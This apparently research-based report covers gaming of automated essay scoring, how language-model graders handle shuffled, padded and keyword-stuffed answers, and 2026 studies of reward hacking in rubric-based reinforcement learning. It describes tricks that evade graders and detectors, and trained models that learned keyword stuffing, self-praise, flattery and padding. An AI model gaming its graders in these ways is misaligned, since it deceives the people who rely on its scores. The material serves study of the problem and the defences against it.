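Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, used statistics and human review to look for the causes of these differences. They suggest that human readers apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater computes a weighted sum of all its features. A reader might decide, for example, that an essay that never engages with the question can't get more than a 3, however fluent it is. With e-rater, fluency can always make up for the missing argument. The report's subject terms include "shell text", the testing researchers' name for memorised filler.

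### Pearson's template detector

Since its launch in 2009, PTE Academic has had a "content gatekeeper", a set of rules that gives zero to any response that is off-topic, unintelligible, of inadequate length or not in English. A template with the topic inserted in the right places can pass all of these checks, so in 2022 Pearson added a detector that gave each response a gaming score between 0 and 1. Responses above a set threshold automatically got no marks.

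Samant and colleagues explain how the essay detector works:

1. Collect templates from websites and from test takers' own essays, and cut them into pieces, because candidates mix parts of different templates.
2. Slide a window of a few words along the new essay and compare it with the pieces and with the question, allowing for small changes in wording.
3. Count the words that match no template, the words that don't come from the question, and the words that match neither, which Samant and colleagues call authentic.
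4. Give these counts, and the same figures as percentages, to a random forest, which estimates how likely it is that the essay relies heavily on templates.

If 200 words of a 250-word essay match templates and another 20 come from the question, the candidate has contributed 30 words, or 12 per cent. When a new template appears, Pearson can add it to the list without retraining the model, as it would have to with a classifier trained on whole essays.

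People find this judgement surprisingly hard. In one exercise, two readers marked each of 4,000 essays as templated or not:

| | Second reader: not templated | Second reader: templated |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: not templated | 698 | 443 |
| First reader: templated | 467 | 2,392 |

The two readers disagreed on 910 essays, or 22.75 per cent. Chance alone would have produced 41.03 per cent disagreement, so kappa is 1 − 22.75 ÷ 41.03, or about 0.446, far below the 0.70 that testing programmes usually want for scores. One reason is that a reader who sees a template for the first time tends to give the writer the benefit of the doubt, and recognises it only after reading several nearly identical essays. A second human reader, the usual safeguard against gaming, is therefore weaker against templates than against nonsense.

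Samant and colleagues trained the detector on 213 essays and tested it on another 106. Experts had labelled each essay as having little, some or significant templating, and only the last group counted as gaming. The detector flagged 32 of the 55 test essays with significant templating and none of the other 51, giving a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 58.2 per cent. Pearson chose a strict threshold because an honest candidate who is wrongly flagged can lose all the marks for the essay.

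The perfect precision rests on very few essays. Even a detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest essays would have about a 7 per cent chance of flagging none in a set of 51. Pearson had also lost the data needed to measure how well the experts agreed on the three labels.

Hughes and Clesham report a larger check on 2,000 randomly chosen essays. Two readers agreed about 1,530 of them, and the machine flagged 16 that both had passed. Pearson re-examined the 16, found large amounts of known template text in all of them, and concluded that none was a false alarm. This is plausible, since the readers may not have known those templates. But the check left out the 470 essays on which the readers disagreed, which are presumably the hardest cases. The reported error rate of about 1 per cent was calculated by dividing the 16 by all 1,530 essays, including the gamed ones. If 1,000 of those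 essays were clean, the false-alarm rate among clean essays was 1.6 per cent before the re-examination.

After each new release, the detection rate jumped, then declined over the following months as candidates switched to new templates. Influencers told their followers that the algorithm had changed, and many now advise them to write about the actual question, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid errors. Samant and colleagues find this encouraging because it amounts to telling people to write correct English. The advice is encouraging up to a point, but a template with well-filled gaps is also harder to detect, so a falling detection rate could result from either less gaming or better-disguised templates.

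### Machine scores in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Pearson began using more human judgement, at least for speaking. People now score the content of two speaking tasks alongside the machine, with a note of how much evidence of gaming the detector found, and a senior rater settles any disagreement. In a field test with 998 people, speaking scores under the old and new systems correlated at .95. This suggests that scores changed little for most candidates, though a few people gaming the test would barely affect the correlation.

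ETS has gone the other way with the TOEFL. It previously said that a machine and a person evaluated every response, with a second person if they disagreed. For the new version, which began in January 2026, ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) names only its AI engine as the scorer of writing and speaking, with human ratings used for training and oversight. Manna et al. (2025), in *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual*, add that people step in when the engine has low confidence and regularly review a random sample. They also write that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, so the exact human share is unclear.

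Some of the new engine's features would have been familiar to Page. For the email-writing task, they include the number of sentences, as a sign of elaboration, and hedge words and verbs such as "might", as signs of politeness. A coach could quickly teach students to write more sentences and add hedges. The features also include coherence and similarity to the question, and nobody outside ETS knows how much weight each feature gets.

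Manna and colleagues report that the engine's writing scores correlated at .86 with human scores, slightly above the .85 between two people. But the engine was compared with the average of two people's marks, as in the 2012 vendor comparison, and an average is easier to match than one person's marks. If the two raters' marks have the same spread, the engine's correlation with a single person would be about .83. For speaking, the engine's correlation was lower than that between two people even before this adjustment (.89 against .96).

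The GRE has had only one essay, with a 30-minute limit, since September 2023. E-rater still scores every essay, according to ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025), which does not explain how its score is combined with a human one. When e-rater's score was used only to check the human score, padding that raised the e-rater score by a point did not change the final result, provided the two scores stayed close enough. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining the two scores instead, and under the averaging rule that ETS later published, the same padding can add half a point. The test's word processor also has a cut-and-paste function, so test takers can repeat a paragraph in seconds. To detect copied and memorised essays, trained ETS analysts use similarity-detection software on every essay, according to ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*.

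Some American states rely heavily on machine scoring. Government Technology reports that machines alone scored about 90 per cent of the essays on New Jersey's state tests in one recent year. In Texas, an engine trained on 3,000 marked answers scores the state's STAAR tests first, and at least a quarter of the answers then go to human scorers. This allowed the state to cut its temporary scorers from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

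Texas also publishes the reasons its engine flags an answer, and ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* lists them. The table compares the tricks described above with that list. The matches are inferred from the wording of the flags, not from test results.

| Trick | Flag that should catch it |
|---|---|
| One sentence repeated 64 times | mostly duplicated text |
| A short story in place of an essay | off-topic language |
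| The question pasted in as the answer | mainly material from the question or its sources |
| Two honest sentences and a list of keywords | none that clearly applies |
| A template with the topic inserted | none that clearly applies |

The flags work well against crude tricks. According to The Austin Chronicle, an answer also goes to a person if the engine's confidence in its score is low, either because the answer falls between two scores or because it contains unfamiliar language. A memorised template may not meet either condition, since its writer is imitating an ordinary good essay.

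That leaves the random part of the human sample, which is smaller than 25 per cent because flagged and low-confidence answers count towards that figure. If those made up 15 per cent of all answers, people would read another 10 per cent, chosen at random from the remaining 85. A gamed answer that was neither flagged nor low-confidence would then have about a 12 per cent chance of being read by a person.

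### How common gaming is

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often test-takers use templates. In Pearson's exercise with 4,000 essays, both readers saw a template in 60 per cent, but the sample may not be representative. Samant and colleagues don't explain how Pearson chose the essays, and a company building a detector has good reason to collect suspicious ones. Their graph of detection rates over time would be more informative if they hadn't removed the percentages and dates to protect proprietary information.

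Appeals don't expose gaming either, because a student whose padded essay got an extra point has no reason to ask for a second reading. More than a third of the STAAR tests that the Dallas school district submitted for human rescoring in 2025 came back with higher scores, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), but the district had presumably chosen tests that it suspected the machine had marked too harshly.

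A random audit would give at least a minimum estimate of how many essays were gamed. Readers would need a list of known templates, since they miss the ones they haven't seen before, and would have to look for gaming specifically instead of just marking the essay again. Pearson's check of 2,000 essays came close to such an audit. The number of essays that both readers flagged would have given a rough lower limit for one test at one time, but Hughes and Clesham report only how often the readers agreed.

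## Tests of language-model graders on shuffled, padded and keyword-laden answers

The graders in the earlier sections either learned from marked answers or compared answers with words and model sentences written by a developer. A language-model grader is a large language model that marks answers by following instructions in plain English. It doesn't need marked answers for each new question, and it may reject a list of keywords that a weighted sum would accept. Most of the models researchers have tested as graders date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current models probably fail less often than the figures below suggest, though they may still fail in the same ways.

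### How a rubric prompt is graded

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, print a typical prompt. It describes the model as an expert grader, then gives the question, a reference answer, the student's answer and a marking scheme. One of their schemes has five labels: correct, contradictory, partially correct, irrelevant and "non-domain", which covers replies with no subject content. The model must return a label and a brief justification. The sample question is what mitochondria do, and the reference answer is that they generate most of the cell's ATP, the molecule that cells use for energy. The student writes that the mitochondria is "the powerhouse of the cell". This answer is hard to mark because a student can recite the phrase without knowing what it means.

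The model responds to the prompt by generating likely next words, and a small program extracts the label from the reply. In this design the model writes its justification after the label, so the justification can't have influenced the label and may not give the real reason for it. Other designs require the justification first.

If a rubric has several criteria, the prompt can contain all of them and ask for a total. Alternatively, a program can send a separate prompt for each criterion and add up the verdicts:

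score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is 1 if the model judges that the answer meets criterion 1, and 0 otherwise, and w₁ is the number of points for that criterion. This is a weighted sum like Page's, except that people choose the weights and the model's judgments replace the counts of commas and long words.

A language model may grade the same answer differently when the same prompt is run again. Deng and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and passed an answer to a person if too few runs agreed. As they raised the required level of agreement, accuracy on correct-or-incorrect marking rose from 77.4 to 81.1 per cent, and the share of answers the model marked fell from 98.2 to 85.6 per cent.

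### A criterion that only requires a mention

Suppose a question asks why a plant cell swells in pure water but doesn't burst. Water enters by osmosis, because the solution inside the cell is more concentrated than the water outside, and the rigid cell wall limits the swelling. A teacher could write either of these rubrics, with one point per criterion:

- Rubric A: the answer mentions osmosis; the answer mentions the cell wall.
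- Rubric B: the answer explains that water enters because the solution inside is more concentrated; the answer explains that the cell wall limits the swelling.

The table shows what three invented answers would get from a grader that applied each criterion exactly as written.

| Answer | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|
| "Water gets in because it's saltier inside, and the stiff cell wall stops it stretching." | 1 | 2 |
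| "Osmosis dissolves the cell wall, so the cell is too soft to burst." | 2 | 0 |
| "osmosis, cell wall, membrane, water" | 2 | 0 |

Under rubric A, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one. The grader has made no mistake, because the wrong answer does mention osmosis. The fault is in the rubric, as it was in Edgenuity's keyword rule, so a better model would not fix it. A model might use its own judgement and withhold the point, but then it would no longer be applying the teacher's rubric.

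Under rubric B, a grader can still mistake a mention of osmosis for an explanation of it. That would be the model's error, and a better model might avoid it. Most of the experiments below test for this kind of error, in which the grader accepts an answer its instructions should exclude.

### What the older cases predict

A language model learns by predicting words in sequence, so word order affects its output much more than it affects a score based on a keyword list. Shuffled answers, which fooled Ding and colleagues' classifier more than any other kind, should therefore not fool a language-model grader, and neither should BABEL's essays.

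A fluent answer that repeats the rubric's wording may still pass because it resembles one that meets the criteria. Memorised templates are similarly hard to detect because they resemble ordinary good essays.

Graders with this weakness probably can't be identified by how closely they agree with human marks, as was true of the older graders that Ding and colleagues tested.

### Shuffled words

*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) reports a contest in which graders received a source text, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 0 to 100. Most of the answers came from other language models. The organisers also shuffled the words of some answers and paired others with an unrelated source text. Either change should have brought the rating close to 0.

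| Grader | Average rating, unaltered | Average rating, answer shuffled or source swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI, April 2025) | 65.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, 2025) | 82.9 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | 62.5 | 55.4 |

GPT-4.1 nano rejected most of the altered answers, while Mistral 7B rated them almost as highly, on average, as the ordinary ones. Mistral's ratings are spread almost as widely as the scale allows, which suggests that it gave nearly every answer either 0 or 100. If so, it gave full marks to about 62 per cent of the ordinary answers and 55 per cent of the altered ones.

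The prediction about shuffled words holds for one model, partly for another and not for the third. However, the averages combine shuffled answers with swapped sources, so they don't show how shuffling alone affected the ratings. Some answers were also as short as "TRUE, SECTION C", which means the same in any order.

One other test changed the question, and another replaced the answer with one to a different question. Ratings fell less in both. Gemma's averages were 59 and 67, Mistral's were 58 and 59, and GPT-4.1 nano's were 26 and 49, though the paper's text and captions differ on which test produced which averages. The smaller drops fit the prediction about fluent text, since an answer to the wrong question is still well-formed. But a few of the high ratings were deserved, because some of the answering models had correctly said that the source text couldn't answer the altered question.

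Šindelář and Bojar suggest treating disagreement between graders as a warning sign. They sorted the ratings into low, middle and high bands, and pairs of graders put the same ordinary answer in the same band 68 to 82 per cent of the time. For shuffled answers, agreement fell to between 47 and 57 per cent. The check failed when they shuffled the question instead, because two of the graders then agreed 85 per cent of the time.

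### Words copied from the question

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* tests three simulated tricks on two graders, GPT-4 and ACTA. ACTA is a trained grader that finds the most similar answer in a store of human-marked ones and copies its mark. In one trick, a student who can't answer a medical question copies words from its description of the patient. The table shows the share of bad answers that each grader accepted.

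| Trick | ACTA | ACTA after training on all three tricks | ACTA after training on the other two | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the patient description | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Correct answer mixed with a wrong one | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

Adversarial training worked well on the mixed answers even when the training set contained none of them. It did not help with copied words unless the training set included examples of them. Combining ACTA with four models trained on medical and scientific text lowered the rates a little further, to 1.4, 2.9 and 3.5 per cent after training on all three tricks.

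GPT-4 received only the question and the student's answer, with no rubric or reference answer, so it relied on its own medical knowledge. Prompts that included sample correct answers did worse overall. GPT-4 marked only 100 answers per trick, so its true error rate on copied words could be between about 6 and 19 per cent, and it may have been no worse than ACTA was before its extra training. The difference on mixed answers is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 also marked about 7 per cent of real answers wrongly, so it was not clearly the better grader for honest students.

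GPT-4 did worst on loose words copied from the question, which are close to word salad, and best on mixed answers, which contain a correct diagnosis. The older cases suggest the opposite order.

Developers of search engines increasingly use language models to judge whether a passage answers a query, often on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (contains the exact answer). This is similar to grading short answers, with the query as the question, the passage as the student's answer, and the scale as the rubric. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) inserted either the whole query or its separate words into passages that deserved a 0, then tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on them.

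In one version of the test, each passage was 100 words drawn at random. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave a 3 to about 26 per cent of the passages that contained the whole query. Prompts that required an explanation or split the task into steps produced fewer such errors. GPT-4o, a newer model from May 2024, mostly avoided them.

The other version used real passages that were irrelevant to the query. These fooled the models more often, though GPT-4 usually gave them only a 1, meaning "related". That is a small error, because a search engine had already selected these passages as possible matches. Students are more likely to write something like these passages than a string of random words, so this version is a better guide to grading.

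Query words in a passage also explain some of GPT-4's ordinary mistakes. The passages it wrongly accepted contained 80 per cent of the query's words on average, against 69 per cent in those it rightly rejected. Alaofi and colleagues say that matching words influence human judges too. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026), a preliminary study, extends the test to keywords and reworded queries in several languages and concludes that relevance judges need better defences.

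### Content that the student did not supply

Deng and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, by replacing students' answers to school science questions with fixed texts. Some had no content, such as "I don't know". Others contained praise for the answer, instructions to mark it correct or an imitation of the format of a score. The model rejected more than 90 per cent of the replacement answers in every category. Large models have mostly ignored instructions hidden in answers, though some smaller ones have followed them.

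The bare word "solution" did best. Qwen marked it correct 4.6 per cent of the time and partially correct another 5 per cent. On a question about the masses of the solutions in two cups, the model marked "solution" correct and wrote that the student "correctly explains" that the masses would be equal because the concentrations were the same. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model had reconstructed this explanation from the question and the reference answer. "Solution" was also a keyword for that question, so the mark may be partly due to keyword matching.

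GPT-4's justifications in the medical study point to the same fault. When the copied words did not indicate the disease, the model sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and then credited the student with it. In other cases, it accepted a list of the patient's symptoms because they fitted the expected diagnosis.

A language model can give credit for a meaning that isn't there, whereas a keyword program credits words without checking what they mean. The model does this because it is good at inferring what a vague or garbled text was probably about, an ability that helps it grade clumsy writing. This may also explain why scores for shuffled answers did not fall to 0 in the ELOQUENT contest, since a model that can unscramble a sentence may grade the unscrambled version.

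BABEL's essays have no meaning for a grader to recover, and they are not known to have been tested on a language model with a scoring rubric. The closest scored tests used older neural networks trained on marked essays. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020), one network gave a BABEL essay 22 out of 30 and another gave it 18. Rare words such as "legerdemain" lowered the second network's score, whereas e-rater's vocabulary feature had rewarded them.

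*ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, describes pasting old BABEL text into the free version of ChatGPT and asking it to rewrite and evaluate the passages. ChatGPT turned the nonsense into sensible sentences about war and isolationism. It credited one paragraph with "strong philosophical ambition" but warned that several word choices made the meaning unclear. It called a worse paragraph "semantically unstable" and corrected a claim about the brain receiving neutrinos.

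The blog correctly complains that ChatGPT never called the text nonsense, but the criticisms ChatGPT did make would probably lose an essay many marks under a rubric that required a clear argument. The blogger did not ask for a score, so the test doesn't show whether a BABEL essay would still get a 5. Someone could find out in an afternoon by asking ChatGPT to score Perelman's published essays with a guide like the GRE's.

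### Length, padding and synonyms

Writing more was the most reliable way to raise an e-rater score, but the evidence on whether language models also reward length is mixed. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human scores in the ASAP 2.0 essay collection correlated with word count at .71, about what Perelman found for 25-minute essays, while the language model's scores depended on length much less. In a second collection, ELLIPSE, the model's scores correlated with length at .33 and the human scores at .18.

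These correlations don't show what padding would add, because they come from ordinary essays, in which extra length usually brings extra content. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested something closer to padding by rewriting passages to make them longer and having language models judge their relevance again. Lengthening tended to raise the labels of passages that had started low, and it could lower the labels of highly relevant ones. If essay graders behave the same way, padding would help weak students most and might lower strong students' marks.

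Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, had two language models answer university-level and graduate-level questions, sometimes in a plain style and sometimes in a long-winded, evasive or self-contradictory one. Four separate graders, using models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 2 2B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The gamed answers mostly scored lower, though a few graders scored the evasive answers slightly higher than the plain ones. Graders were harder to fool when they had to choose between right and wrong than when they could give partial credit. But the models wrote each gamed answer from scratch and were told that the evasive ones need not be accurate. The lower scores may therefore reflect lost content rather than resistance to gaming, a problem that the score-lift method avoids by altering an existing answer.

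No study appears to have tested whether language-model essay graders favour rare vocabulary either. Deng and colleagues replaced words in short answers with supposed synonyms, which reduced grading accuracy more than typing errors or any other change they tried. In one case the software turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", and the grader rightly marked it wrong. In another, the substitutions garbled an answer about topaz, and the grader wrote that the student had named quartz, a word the answer did not contain. A student who swaps in half-understood synonyms would therefore run a risk with this grader that they would not have run with e-rater's vocabulary features.

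### Whether the criteria are judged separately

Scoring each criterion separately should limit gaming, because good style could then earn marks only for style. *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) tested this on summaries of scientific papers. A language model scored each summary from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including correctness, conciseness and readability. The researchers then damaged the summaries to target particular criteria. For correctness, they inserted either a sentence from a related summary or sports news, such as a report of the 2024 Olympic basketball final.

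Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, still gave the summaries with sports news more than 4 out of 5 for correctness. Further training on scores for undamaged summaries made its scores higher. Training it to prefer low scores for damaged summaries made it score everything too low, until the researchers added undamaged summaries to that stage. It then gave high scores to undamaged summaries, about 3 to those with subtle damage and about 1 to those with obvious damage.

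The researchers chose those targets themselves, without human marks. An accurate summary with one stray sentence about basketball arguably deserves more than a 1 for correctness, so the original model's 4 may be more reasonable than it looks. The test summaries also had the same kinds of damage as the training summaries, so the retrained model might not detect padding that stays on the subject. ETS's BABEL detector was also tested on the same kinds of damage it was trained on.

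Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate criteria inside the models. They used 25 small open models and essays from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. The experiment worked roughly like this:

1. Take good essays and have another language model damage one quality in each, such as the grammar, while leaving the rest alone. Two trained human raters check the result.
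2. Record the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) for the good and damaged versions. The average difference between them gives a "direction" for grammar.
3. Add that direction to the activations while the model scores an essay with damaged grammar, and measure how far the score moves.
4. Repeat step 3 with the direction for a different quality, such as vocabulary.

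The grammar direction repaired the score better than the vocabulary direction, but only by about 2 per cent of the effect. The difference should have been much larger if the model judged grammar separately. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the halo effect from human ratings, in which one overall impression influences every mark.

These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and the largest had about 10 billion parameters. Commercial graders may separate criteria better. If they don't, all six scores on a six-criterion rubric could reflect one general impression, and polished prose would raise the mark for argument as well as style.

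### Agreement as a warning sign

ACTA is the clearest case of a grader whose agreement figures hid a weakness. On real medical answers it scored .98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. Before its extra training, it also accepted 43.5 per cent of answers that hedged between a right and a wrong diagnosis.

Alaofi and colleagues compared 27 combinations of model and prompt and found that those that agreed better with human judges tended to make smaller errors on keyword-stuffed passages. The correlation was −.68, so agreement accounted for less than half of the variation in error size. The simplest prompt did well on agreement but badly on the stuffed passages.

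Agreement with human raters may be more closely linked to resistance to keyword stuffing in search than in education. Search engines often retrieve irrelevant passages because they contain the query's words, so a sample of search results already includes many natural examples of keyword stuffing. A judge that rates these passages as relevant will agree less with human raters. Honest student essays include few such examples, so a testing company would have to add altered versions of real answers to the set it uses to validate the grader.

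## Models trained against language-model rubric graders

In most of the tests so far, a person thought of a trick and tried it on a grader. Reinforcement learning can also produce tricks without anyone designing them. A developer has a language model answer thousands of questions, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the grader overrates some kind of answer, the model will tend to write more of that kind.

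A simple program can check whether an answer in mathematics or programming is right. Medical advice and explanations of research can't be checked this way, so developers have begun to have a language model grade them against a rubric. Five papers published between May and October 2026 examine how this can go wrong.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method. Each training question has its own rubric. Criteria for things the answer should do have positive weights, and criteria for things it should avoid have negative ones. The grader decides whether each criterion k holds (gₖ = 1) or not (gₖ = 0), and the reward is

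R = [Σ wₖgₖ over the positive criteria + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over the negative criteria] ÷ Σ |wₖ|

The result lies between 0 and 1. One question in the medical training data asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A simplified rubric might have these three criteria:

- says that it is most common between the ages of 1 and 4 (5 points)
- explains that loose ligaments make young children prone to it (3 points)
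- gives treatment advice that nobody asked for (−2 points)

| Answer | Reward deserved | Reward from a careless grader |
|---|---|---|
| A: the age range only | (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B: the age range, the explanation and treatment advice | (5 + 3 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C: the age range and the bare words "ligament laxity" | (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7 | 1.0 |

Three of the 2026 studies train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, often 16, and the program standardises their rewards much as e-rater standardises its features. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If a group has three answers like A and one like C, the careless grader's rewards become −0.58 for each A and +1.73 for C, so one mistaken mark trains the model to write more answers like C and fewer like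 A.

Lazare Simmons, the boy who beat Edgenuity, needed a handful of assignments and a parent's guess about keywords. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model went through 12,519 questions five times and wrote 16 answers to each question on every pass, about a million scored answers in all. The model never saw the rubrics, and it could learn to game them without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores higher. The shortcut only has to turn up by chance in some answers, since training cannot reinforce an answer that the model never writes.

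### The proxy-gold gap

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers during training. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. The difference between their scores is the proxy-gold gap. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so it could not do all the grading.

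For the largest model on medical questions, the scores from Sonnet and GPT-4o mini both rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46. Meanwhile, the model received about 95 to 98 per cent of the available reward on its training questions.

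The size of the gap means little by itself, because a lenient grader and a strict one also differ on answers that don't game the grading. But a constant difference in leniency can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. The alternative explanation is that Sonnet's errors changed as the answers changed, for instance because it scores long answers too low.

Yang and colleagues also found that the share of criteria GPT-4o mini credited and Sonnet rejected averaged 40.4 per cent on medicine and 37.3 per cent on science in the later part of training. In their check at step 600, the share that Sonnet credited and GPT-4o mini rejected was at most 3.1 per cent, so nearly all of the disagreement favoured the model being trained.

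Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at credit that the model in training, Qwen2.5 7B, had recently gained. They took the criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but not 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all rejected.

| Training grader | Agreement with panel on the untrained model's answers | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
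|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The grader that agreed better with the panel was also more reliable during training. GPT-4o mini judged five in six medical criteria correctly, but two-thirds of the late gains were false, which would have been hard to predict from its accuracy alone. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points on the medical questions.

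Training against the weak grader still improved the model. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. Based on the paper's table, it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper reports a quarter in its text. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316.

### What the graders let through

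Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They had a language model describe each failure and another sort the descriptions:

| What the grader did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted one part of a requirement that had two | 32.9% |
| Accepted an answer on the right topic without the precise claim | 21.1% |
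| Inferred a claim that the answer never made | 17.9% |
| Accepted a claim without the required reason or qualification | 16.6% |
| Other, such as accepting a related concept or too short a list | about 11% |

The grading prompt said that a response had to meet every part of a criterion, so the most common error was a failure to follow instructions. The inferred claims resemble the case where Qwen 2.5 read a whole explanation into the word "solution".

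The mix of error types barely changed during training. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that the trained model increasingly wrote the kinds of answers that graders already tended to overrate, rather than exploiting an unusual weakness.

### Planting a bias to see whether training finds it

In an ordinary training run, nobody can tell exactly how much of a score the answer deserved. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the grader's score as

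score = true quality + bias + noise

They define reward hacking as training in which the average bias term rises while average true quality stays level or falls. To measure the two separately, they deliberately introduced a bias. One grader scored each answer by its rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer contained a particular irrelevant feature. They used the rubric score alone as the measure of quality.

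Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with four planted features, on an instruction-following dataset and on health questions. The table gives the training step at which hacking began, which they defined as the point where the bonus had visibly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health |
|---|---|---|
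| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Warm, well-wishing tone | did not occur | 68 |
| A fixed structure, such as three sections | 301 | did not occur |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

With the bonus for words, the model trained on instructions learned to fill its answers with "empower" and related words. One of the programs that later examined the logs labelled this "empower_keyword_stuffing". On health questions, the model began ending its answers with phrases such as "feel free to ask".

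Wang and colleagues found that the model picked up a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was more common in bad answers than in good ones, and the model took longest to pick it up. The evidence for this pattern comes from six runs. In the two cases without hacking, Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in the answers for the model to come across them by chance.

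The models also lost some real ability through hacking. Qwen3 4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training on health questions without a bonus. It scored 44.4 after training with the bonus for words and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. The researchers planted these biases, so the experiment doesn't show how often real graders have them. But Wang and colleagues cite earlier training projects that reported self-praise and flattery without any planted bonus.

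### When the rubric is at fault

A better grader can't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medicine with the untrained model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. When the same three models judged without rubrics, they preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, suggest why:

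| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might be wrong or long-winded. The largest improvement was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share satisfied rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent.

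Longer answers to the same question earned more points for content and contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to those points. The longer answers had more errors because they contained more claims, and the model doesn't seem to have become more careless.

The judges without rubrics were not quite neutral. They were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, and training had produced the fault they were told to penalise. Milder instructions might have narrowed the difference. On HealthBench, where 22.5 per cent of the rubric weight concerns correctness or things to avoid, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points rather than 1.02.

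Some criteria in the training data are keyword rules. Yang and colleagues print the full rubric for the question about nursemaid's elbow, which has 16 criteria although the answer fits in one sentence. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and a grader that enforces it correctly is checking for keywords, as Edgenuity's program did. Another requires two names for the condition to appear at least twice each, and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A fourth requires the answer to be brief.

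The rubrics also reveal much of the content they test. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubric in the untrained model's prompt, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Training without the rubric never raised the score that high.

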